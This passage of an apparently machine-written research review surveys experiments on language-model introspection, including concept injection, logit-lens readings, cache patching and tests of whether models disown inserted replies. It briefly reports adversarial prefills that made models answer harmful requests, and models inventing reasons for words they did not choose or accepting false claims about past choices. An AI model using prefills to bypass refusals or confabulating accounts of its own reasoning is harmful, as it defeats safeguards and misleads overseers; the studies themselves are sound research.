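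The 1.05 bits came mostly from a few concepts. The table shows how often the model chose each concept when that concept was planted, and how often on average across all nine. The last column is calculated from the other two and gives the chance that a choice of that concept was right.

| Concept | Chosen when planted | Chosen on average | Chance that this choice was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 99.7% | 43.0% | 26% |
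| Truth | 95.6% | 32.1% | 33% |
| Love | 38.9% | 4.8% | 89% |
| Fear | 10.2% | 1.6% | 73% |
| Death | 5.9% | 10.7% | 6% |
| Bread | 0.2% | 0.2% | 11% |

The near-perfect figure for programming is misleading on its own, because the model also chose programming for many other concepts. The model answered "love" less often, but that answer was much more informative. Averaged over all nine concepts, the probability of the right choice was about 30%, compared with 11% for guessing.

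### From the middle layers to the output

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues read these choices from layer 62 with a logit lens, which Li also used to find when an answer settled. They used the same method to track the probability of "yes" across layers. Runs with and without an injection began to differ near layer 48, several layers above the steered range. The gap was widest at layers 58 to 62, where the probability of "yes" after an injection approached 100%, and shrank sharply in the last two or three layers. Information about the concept's identity also peaked at layers 61 and 62 and then fell, so the model's actual output contains less of it than the 1.66 bits suggest.

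The two larger models showed the same late decline, as did Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026). When Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B denied detecting an injection, the ratio of "yes" to "no" in their middle layers was often 10 to 1,000 times as high as in runs without an injection. Injection lowered this ratio for simple questions whose answer is "no", so the rise did not reflect a general preference for "yes".

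Pearson-Vogel and colleagues call the capacity latent, meaning it is present inside the model but often missing from its answers. They suggest, without testing, that training may discourage models from claiming unusual abilities, that such claims may be unlikely continuations of ordinary text, or that models may default to "no" when a question is unfamiliar. The logit lens reads intermediate states as though they were final, so a high value at layer 60 shows only that the state there favours "yes" when read this way. Later layers may lower that value for reasons unrelated to suppression.

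### Control questions and raised uncertainty

Planting a concept might make "yes" more likely for any question, or make the model less certain of every answer. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues checked this by asking 34 questions unrelated to introspection after the same kind of injection. The table gives the largest average changes in the probability of "yes" with the correct description.

| Type of question | Example | Largest change (percentage points) |
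|---|---|---|
| Clearly "yes" or clearly "no" | Is the Earth a planet? | under 0.2 |
| No agreed answer | Does pineapple belong on pizza? | 8.0 |
| "No", but often misunderstood | Do snakes have eyelids? | 25.8 |
| Whether a concept was injected | | 39.1 |

The questions with clear answers are a weak control. If the log odds of "yes" start at −12, adding 4.4 nats raises the probability only from 0.0006% to 0.05%, so a strong general bias toward "yes" would hardly show. The questions with no agreed answer are a more sensitive control, because their average probability of "yes" is near 50%. Adding 4.4 nats to even odds would raise "yes" from 50% to almost 99%, a much larger change than the 8 points observed.

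The misleading questions are harder to dismiss, though there were only four. In several conditions, the model's answers to them shifted more than its answer to the question about injection. This suggests that a planted concept can make the model less certain and so weaken a "no" it was not sure of. However, with the explanatory document, the answer to the question about injection shifted more than the answers to any group of controls.

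If injection only raised uncertainty, the probability of "yes" would move toward 50% but not past it. Even with no false positives, accuracy could then be at most (50% + 100%) / 2 = 75%. The main model reached 84% in two conditions, and Qwen2.5-72B reached 96.6% in its best one, so greater uncertainty cannot fully explain those results. Greater uncertainty could account for the 70% accuracy with the correct description and the explanatory document.

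It could also account for much of what happened in Llama-3.3-70B, whose best-known figure, 75.2%, is almost exactly at the limit. With the explanatory document, accuracy was 37.9% and the false positive rate was 97%, which implies that the rate of "yes" answers fell from 97% without an injection to about 73% with one. This is also a move toward 50%, but from above.

With the correct description and the poetic document, the main model said "yes" 47% of the time without an injection and less often with one. Neither greater uncertainty nor a preference for "yes" explains this drop, and it isn't successful detection either.

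Random vectors had little effect. In 16 of the 24 conditions, the experimenters replaced each concept vector with a random vector of the same length. The random vectors raised the probability of "yes" by an average of 0.24 percentage points, compared with 21.1 points for the concept vectors. In one condition, however, the random vectors raised it by 10.9 points, compared with 45.1 for the concept vectors.

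The model also largely failed to report another change to its cache. In a preliminary experiment, the first turn's cache came from a version of the model that became broadly harmful after fine-tuning, and the original model answered using that cache. The probability of "yes" rose by only 0.8 percentage points for the question about injection and by 11.9 points for the questions with no agreed answer. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues do not interpret this as detection.

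### Detecting an intervention or something unusual

In a test with only normal and injected runs, "someone changed my activations" and "something is unusual" are true in exactly the same runs. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) adds "gaslight" trials to separate the two claims. In these trials, the prompt pushes the model toward a concept, for example by telling it that it "can't stop thinking about" the concept, but nobody changes the activations.

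When the models could choose only between an injection and no injection, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B had few false positives in normal trials and detected a fair share of the real injections, but they frequently reported an injection in the gaslight trials. When prompt manipulation was added as a third option, Llama performed near chance and mostly chose injection, while Qwen mostly chose "no intervention". Gemma-3-27B also largely passed the two-way test and failed the three-way test. Singh and colleagues conclude that the reports could come from a general sensitivity to irregularity.

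They also argue that even a perfect score would not establish introspection in a strong sense. A rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever a vector exceeds a certain length could detect injections reliably without representing anything about the model's own processing. They reserve the term "introspection" for second-order computation, in which one internal state represents something about another.

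Pearson-Vogel and colleagues do not claim to have shown this. They define introspection more narrowly, as an accurate report that is causally connected to an internal state and that an outsider could not give without special access. They reply to the objection about irregularity that text also changes a model's internal states. A model that confuses the two kinds of intervention may have access to a change but be wrong about its source.

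They did not run the three-way test, and Singh and colleagues' result may not carry over, because in most of their models the injection covered the question. But the success of the false description about fine-tuning suggests the same conclusion, since the model seems to report a change without distinguishing what kind it was.

In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) argue that a detector of anything unusual should also respond to random vectors. They injected a vector at one of ten labelled words in a prompt and asked three models which word it was, with "none" as another option. The models chose the right label in 44% to 66% of cases on average. With random vectors of the same length, they did so in 0% to 7% of cases and reported an injection about as rarely as when there was none.

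However, the comparison favours the concept vectors. Zou and colleagues selected the 300 concepts from a large vocabulary whose positions the models reported most accurately, but did not screen the random vectors. Later layers may also do little with a random vector, which would leave no irregularity to detect. Noise is a poor substitute for a gaslight prompt, which is unusual in a meaningful way. Lindsey found that random vectors had to be much larger before Opus 4.1 reported them, and that it then did so in 9 of 100 trials.

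### Detection without the content

A model may reliably notice an injection without having access to the concept. Lederman and Mahowald tested this with 821 concepts. Qwen3-235B reported an injection in 53.9% of coherent replies at the layer where it did so most often, but it named the right concept in no more than 13.9% at any layer. Of its 4,733 specific wrong guesses, 74.8% were "apple". Both models tested tended to guess common, concrete and pleasant words, whatever the planted concept was.

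Correct guesses also came later in the reply than wrong ones. "Apple" and other wrong guesses appeared after about 12 words, while correct guesses appeared after about 15 words when the injection was at layer 20 and about 43 when it was at layer 35. Lederman and Mahowald infer that the models first detect an anomaly and then guess. They also infer that a correct guess usually comes from the steering itself, which pushes the text toward the concept as the reply continues.

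To test this, they stopped the injection at the end of the user's message, so the change could reach the reply only through the cache. In this test, the model had also processed the question under steering. Qwen3-235B reported injections nearly as often as before, but it mentioned the planted concept much less often when the injection was in the middle or later layers.

Their controls also show that plain factual questions can fail to reveal a preference for "yes" that depends on the setting. At many layers, Qwen was as likely to report an injection in another model as in itself. When a prompt had the same structure as the injection prompt, Qwen claimed in 29% of coherent replies at one of the better layers that it felt as though it had hands. It reported its own injected thoughts more often than this at the better layers, and Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models do detect injections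 there.

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues reply that choosing one of nine concepts requires information about content. All 24 of their conditions gave at least 0.52 bits of information. A signal that only indicated "something is unusual" could not produce this. Their main model also identified concepts better in conditions where it detected injections better (correlation 0.68). But the correlations in the two larger models were only 0.23 and 0.19 and could be due to chance.

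### Persistence of the concept

Lederman and Mahowald answer the results with the list of concepts by arguing that information about content may be available in the cache without being part of any report. Suppose the experimenters plant "love", and the first turn's entries still carry something close to it when the model reads the list. Attention could match those entries with the word "love" in the list, and the model could then give that item's number. It could do this without representing that someone had planted the concept, just as it might after an ordinary conversation about love.

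The shuffled numbers rule out a simpler version of this objection, in which the steering just makes the word "love" more likely as output. They don't rule out matching, and Pearson-Vogel and colleagues acknowledge this. The researchers call their finding "concept-specific intervention reporting" and say that none of their results requires a second-order process.

In their own results, the model identified the planted concept best in a condition where its yes-or-no answers were at chance. This supports the distinction, because the model could use the concept to choose from a list without being able to tell whether there had been an injection. A useful control would ask the model to pick a number from the same list for another reason, such as which word best fits the conversation so far. If it chose the planted concept just as often, the list test would measure only how long a concept persists.

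### Components behind the reports

Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, traced detection to a circuit in Gemma3-27B. As Pearson-Vogel and colleagues describe it, "gate" features in the later layers produce the default answer that there was no injection. Earlier features, called evidence carriers, respond to an injection and suppress the gates, so the model can report it. Macar and colleagues also found that detection and identification use separate circuits in different layers, in line with Lederman and Mahowald's results.

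Training to refuse requests seems to strengthen the default. Removing the directions associated with refusal raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false positives rose from 0% to 7.3%. Base models, which have had no such training, lacked the ability. Later training could therefore plausibly cause the decline in the last layers of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, but Pearson-Vogel and colleagues have not tested whether the same features are involved there.

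Zou and colleagues point out two weaknesses in this evidence. The features come from transcoders, which are separately trained approximations of parts of the model and may not match its computation exactly. The detection rates also depend on another language model's grading of written replies. Their test with ten labelled words avoids both problems because they study the model's actual attention heads and read the answer from the first output token.

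Gate heads in the middle layers influenced whether the model reported any position, and one or two router heads in a higher layer influenced which position it named. One experiment combined the gate heads' outputs from a run with an injection at one word with the router heads' outputs from a run with an injection at another. The models named the word from the router heads' run in 38% to 40% of cases and the word from the gate heads' run in 3% to 5%. Restoring the gate heads' normal outputs suppressed reports even when the router heads still supplied a position.

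### Which stored entries carry the report

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues changed all the first turn's entries together. They did not copy smaller groups of entries between the steered and unsteered runs, so their results don't show which positions or layers matter, or whether keys or values do. Their setup would suit such a test, since the text is identical in both runs and there is a difference of about 4.4 nats to recover.

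Comparing token positions first would be the most informative. The question is about an injected thought in "your previous message", which is the short fixed reply, but the experimenters also steered the user's much longer message. If copying only the reply's entries recovered most of the difference, the answer would depend on the message the question refers to. If most of the difference came from the explanatory document's entries, the model would be saying "yes" because of a change outside that message.

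Of the experiments described here, those by Zou and colleagues come closest to this. They altered a single word and left the final token, where the model answers, untouched. The injection could therefore reach the answer only through the keys and values of that word and the tokens after it. The router heads attended mainly to the token directly after the altered word, not to the word itself. When Zou and colleagues redirected this attention to the token after a different word, that word became the most common answer in all three models, though less consistently in Gemma-3-12B. Some of the information about the injection had moved to the next token, much as information about a person's name did in Feng and Steinhardt's binding experiments.

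They also separated changes in what the cache stores from changes in how the final token reads it. For a gate head, the change in an attention score is

Δs = (ΔK · q + K₀ · Δq) / √d

where ΔK is the change in the key, K₀ the original key, q the query in the injected run and Δq the change in the query. The head's output splits in the same way into a part due to changed values and a part due to changed attention weights. Removing the part that came from changed keys or values reduced accuracy more than removing the other part, in all three models. The part with the changed keys also includes the effect of both changes occurring together, so the split is not perfectly even-handed.

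Concepts that the models could locate differed from those they usually missed more in how strongly the query responded to the stored change than in the size of that change. The leading component of the change in the keys was only 1.08 to 1.22 times as large for the concepts they could locate, while the query's response to it was 1.20 to 1.80 times as large. An injection can therefore change the cache substantially and still go unreported if the heads that read the change are poorly aligned with it. These tests changed the outputs of attention heads, not the stored entries, so they don't show which entries would be enough to make an unsteered run report an injection.

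## Whether a model claims words that were written for it

A planted concept can also change how a model answers a question that never mentions injections. Lindsey wrote an out-of-place word into the model's turn, then asked the model whether it had meant to say that word. The model usually answered that it had not, but did so less often when he had planted a matching concept earlier in the conversation. He takes this as evidence that some models check a reply against a stored record of what they were about to say.

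### The inserted word and the planted concept

The user writes "Tell me what word you think about when you read the line below," asks for an immediate answer, and gives a short sentence about something such as a ticking clock. Lindsey writes the model's reply for it, a single random word such as "bread". The user then asks, "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?" The model answers in at most 20 tokens, and another language model judges whether it claimed to have intended the word. The apology rate is the share of answers that disown the word.

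In the injected trials, he added a concept vector to the residual stream at one layer, only on the tokens of the sentence. He took the vectors from his detection test, where he had recorded them at a point when the model was about to talk about the word. He used 50 pairs of sentence and word, five injection strengths, and layers spread evenly through the model.

In Claude Opus 4.1, the matching concept significantly lowered the apology rate within a limited range of layers, with the largest effect slightly more than halfway through the model. Lindsey plots the rates but does not give the numbers. Opus 4 and 4.1 showed the largest reductions of the Claude models he tested, and many of the others showed smaller ones.

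The smaller reductions are weak evidence, because each model's figure is the largest reduction at any layer and strength. If the true apology rate were 90% with and without an injection, the difference between two rates measured on 50 trials each would have a standard error of 6 percentage points, so the largest of several dozen such differences could easily exceed 10 points by chance. Lindsey offset this somewhat by comparing each result with either the uninjected trials or those with an unrelated concept, whichever had the lower apology rate.

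When Opus 4.1 accepted a word, it sometimes invented a reason for having thought of it. In the "bread" example, it claimed the word, began to explain the connection, and then backed away from the explanation. Lindsey did not count such answers as apologies.

### What the injection changes in the cache

The visible text is the same with and without the injection, and the injection ends before the model processes the inserted word, so when the model answers, the two runs differ only in their stored entries, as in Huang and Liu's runs with a shared first digit.

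The injection changes the sentence's entries in the layers above it. The inserted word and the question come later and attend to the sentence, so their entries can change too. Li's field-only edit left later entries unchanged, but here the model processed all the later text with the concept already in place. The experiment therefore shows that the answer depends on the cache, but not which positions matter.

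An injection about two thirds of the way up the model, which worked best in the detection test, had no effect on the apology rate. It changes stored keys and values only in the top third of the model, so changes there are apparently not enough. Entries between the middle and the two-thirds point may be necessary, although the result could also be due to the vectors, which differ from layer to layer.

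This result does not fit well with the idea that the model simply looks up the word it had chosen. In another test, Lindsey used the same request, sentences and vectors but let Opus 4.1 reply for itself. Injecting the vectors two thirds of the way up the model worked best for making it name the planted concept while still copying the sentence correctly. The same layer was therefore the best place to change what the model would say, but injecting there did not change what it claimed to have meant. If the model does use a plan to judge what it meant, it may use an earlier stage of the plan than the final choice of word.

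### What the controls rule out

Injecting an unrelated concept at the same positions tests whether any disturbance would make the model more willing to claim a word. The matching concept reduced apologies more than the unrelated one did, so the content of the injection matters.

This control does not show that the model has a stored intention. A "bread" vector may resemble a plan to say "bread", but it may also make the sentence seem related to bread. An unrelated vector does neither, so the control cannot distinguish between these explanations.

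In the second control, Lindsey injected the matching concept on the question instead of the sentence, and the apology rate did not fall in the same way. The concept therefore has to be present before the inserted word, not just when the model answers. But an injection on the question also comes too late to change how the model processed the sentence, so this control doesn't rule out that explanation either.

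Lindsey also checked that the model could still copy the sentence word for word. The injection therefore probably hadn't erased the sentence, but the model could copy the words even if its representation of their meaning had changed. He suggests that copying may rely on attention heads in earlier layers.

He does not report injecting at the inserted word itself. That test would leave all earlier entries unchanged, so an altered plan could not explain a lower apology rate.

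### Three explanations and the swaps that could separate them

Lindsey favours the explanation that the model consults an earlier plan. Before the reply begins, the model's state represents what it is likely to say. When the user asks about a word in the reply, attention heads compare that word with the stored state. He suggests that the query might represent the actual word and the key the intended one, so a match produces a high attention score.

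The comparison could also happen earlier, as the model processes the inserted word. A token's surprise is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it just beforehand. If the injection raised the probability of "bread" from 0.0001 to 0.3, its surprise would fall from 9.2 to 1.2 nats. The model could store a signal like this at the word and read it when asked, without returning to the plan.

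The last explanation does not assume any record of an intention. On this account, the planted concept makes "bread" seem like a reasonable association with the sentence, so the model claims the word. *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing* raises the general form of this objection, that an intervention may change a report without acting through the state the report is supposed to describe.

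Cache patching could help separate these explanations. An experimenter would run the trial with and without the injection, then copy some of the injected run's entries into the other run, leaving all other entries before the question unchanged. The model would then process only the question again before answering. If it also reprocessed the text between the sentence and the question, copying the sentence's entries would recreate the injected run. To test the question's entries, the experimenter would copy those and have the model process only what follows the question. The table gives the expected effect on how likely the model is to claim the word.

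| Entries copied | The model consults a plan | The model stored the word's surprise | The word seems to fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence | Small, if the plan is stored on later tokens | Small | Large |
| Markers between the sentence and the word | Large | Small | Small |
| Inserted word | Small | Large | Small, unless the model judged the fit there |
| Question | Possibly large | Possibly large | Possibly large |

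Copying the question's entries would not help, because these may already contain the verdict, much as later tokens held a conclusion in Li's experiments.

The first two rows distinguish a plan from a good fit only if the plan has moved from the sentence to later tokens. If the plan stays on the sentence in Lindsey's task, both explanations predict that copying the sentence will have a large effect. Whether a plan moves may depend on the model. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) looked for the tokens that determine a couplet's final rhyme by copying hidden states between runs with different rhymes. In Gemma-3-27B, the influence passed from the last word of the first line to the line break at around layer 30. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, it stayed on the last word, and copying the line break's hidden states had almost no effect.

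The experimenter could repeat the injection and ask instead whether "bread" is a natural association with the sentence. If the injection changed this answer as much as it changed the answer about intention, a better fit would be enough to explain Lindsey's result.

### Patching the user's message directly

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a repeat of Lindsey's inserted-word test with injection in an open model, or a version of these swaps on his task. The open-model replications, such as the one by Pearson-Vogel and colleagues, test whether a model can detect a planted concept, and even on that test *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B* reports a null result.

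The closest experiment is in *From Simulation to Enaction*, where G. and Lindsey (2026) patched the cache of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct directly. They told the model that researchers had written the beginning of its reply in half of all cases. The model had to answer a question, analyse its answer, and finally judge whether the opening had been inserted.

The experimenters used eight pairs of prompts of equal length. One prompt in each pair left the topic open, as in "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting," and the other named a topic, such as haggis. They always gave the model the open prompt, but replaced the keys and values of the user's message with those from the prompt that named a topic.

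| Reply to the open question | Verdict before the swap | Verdict after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own, on a topic it chose | Not inserted | Inserted, in 8 of 8 subject areas |
| Opening inserted, on the named topic | Inserted (probability 0.56–0.99) | Probability of "inserted" below 0.01 in four of five areas, 0.16 in the other |

In the 8 of 8 figure, an area counts as a success if the swap worked at any of the times tried. Swapping at the first generated token worked in five of the eight areas. The second row covers only the five areas where a short inserted opening reliably led to the right verdict.

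The swap could change the verdict even when G. and Lindsey made it after the model had finished its answer and was about to analyse it. The answer's entries were unchanged, so if the verdict had depended only on a mismatch recorded while the model processed the answer, such a late swap should have had no effect. The model must have read the user's message again during the analysis.

They also tested the role of surprise more directly. They had found directions in the residual stream that track how surprising the latest token was, and pushing activations toward high surprise made the model's next predictions less certain. They then split the swap's effect on each layer's attention output into two parts, one along the directions for surprise and uncertainty and the other containing the remainder. Adding only the first part left the verdict unchanged, while adding only the remainder reproduced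 the whole effect. The verdict therefore did not depend on the surprise signal they had identified.

The experiment shows much less clearly whether the model compared its answer with a plan. The replacement entries came from a prompt that names the topic, so the swap changed the stored question as well as any intention. After the first kind of swap, the cache holds a request to describe haggis followed by an answer about some other food, so the model could call the opening inserted just because it does not answer the question. The second kind of swap supplies a question that the inserted opening does answer.

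Sampling two answers to the same open question can't solve this problem. Even if the model picks a different food each time, the caches before the two answers are identical, because the choice happens afterwards. An experimenter could instead use two wordings of the question that both leave the topic open but usually lead to different choices, or take the donor entries from a run with an injected concept, as in Lindsey's test.

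The written analysis is another complication because the model generates it after the swap and before the verdict, so it can differ between runs. The verdict may follow from this analysis and only indirectly from the swapped entries. In a published example without a swap, the model explained its correct verdict by saying that the first sentence was a little more poetic than its usual tone. Lindsey's test has no such text between the question and the judged answer.

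### Disowning a reply without an injection

In other studies, researchers asked models about inserted replies without changing any activations. These studies can't explain the effect of Lindsey's injection, but they show that a model can disown a reply for reasons that don't involve an earlier plan. Some of them call an inserted reply a "prefill", which is different from the prefill processing pass.

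Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?*, put Lindsey's question word for word to ten open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. They had inserted openings that led the models to answer harmful requests they would otherwise refuse. When the opening changed whether the model refused, the models still claimed an average of 25.3% of the replies as intended. Qwen3-14B made the clearest distinction, claiming 12.7% of these replies and 86.8% of those it gave without an inserted opening. The models with 3 and 4 billion parameters made little distinction or claimed the replies with inserted openings more often.

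The result for Qwen depended on the harmful content. When Nguyen and colleagues inserted a harmless opening unrelated to the request, the Qwen models claimed the reply about as often as their own. The two Gemma models still disowned such replies more often than their own. Weakening the models' tendency to refuse also nearly eliminated the difference between inserted and natural replies in all six models tested. However, removing a random direction from the weights had part of the same effect in four of them. A model can therefore disown a reply because the reply breaks a rule, without checking whether it had planned to say it.

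The wording of the question mattered as well. The three larger Qwen models almost always answered no when asked "Did anyone tamper with your response?", whether or not anything had been inserted. Training the models to answer the question about intention more accurately did not improve their answers about tampering.

Models can also recognise inserted text by its style. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) inserted text that contradicted a model's usual preferences on harmless questions. Claude Opus 4.5 recognised 9% to 35% of the insertions, depending on their position, and never disowned its own text. A mismatch in style mainly affected whether models said the text was not theirs, whereas a mismatch in preference mainly affected whether they returned to their usual answer.

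Models can also use visible text to answer questions about their past choices. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) tested fifteen models by telling them they had chosen an option they had rejected, while their original answer remained in the conversation. DeepSeek-R1 accepted the false claim in 1.5% of cases when its original answer included its reasons, and in 51.7% when the answer contained only the choice.
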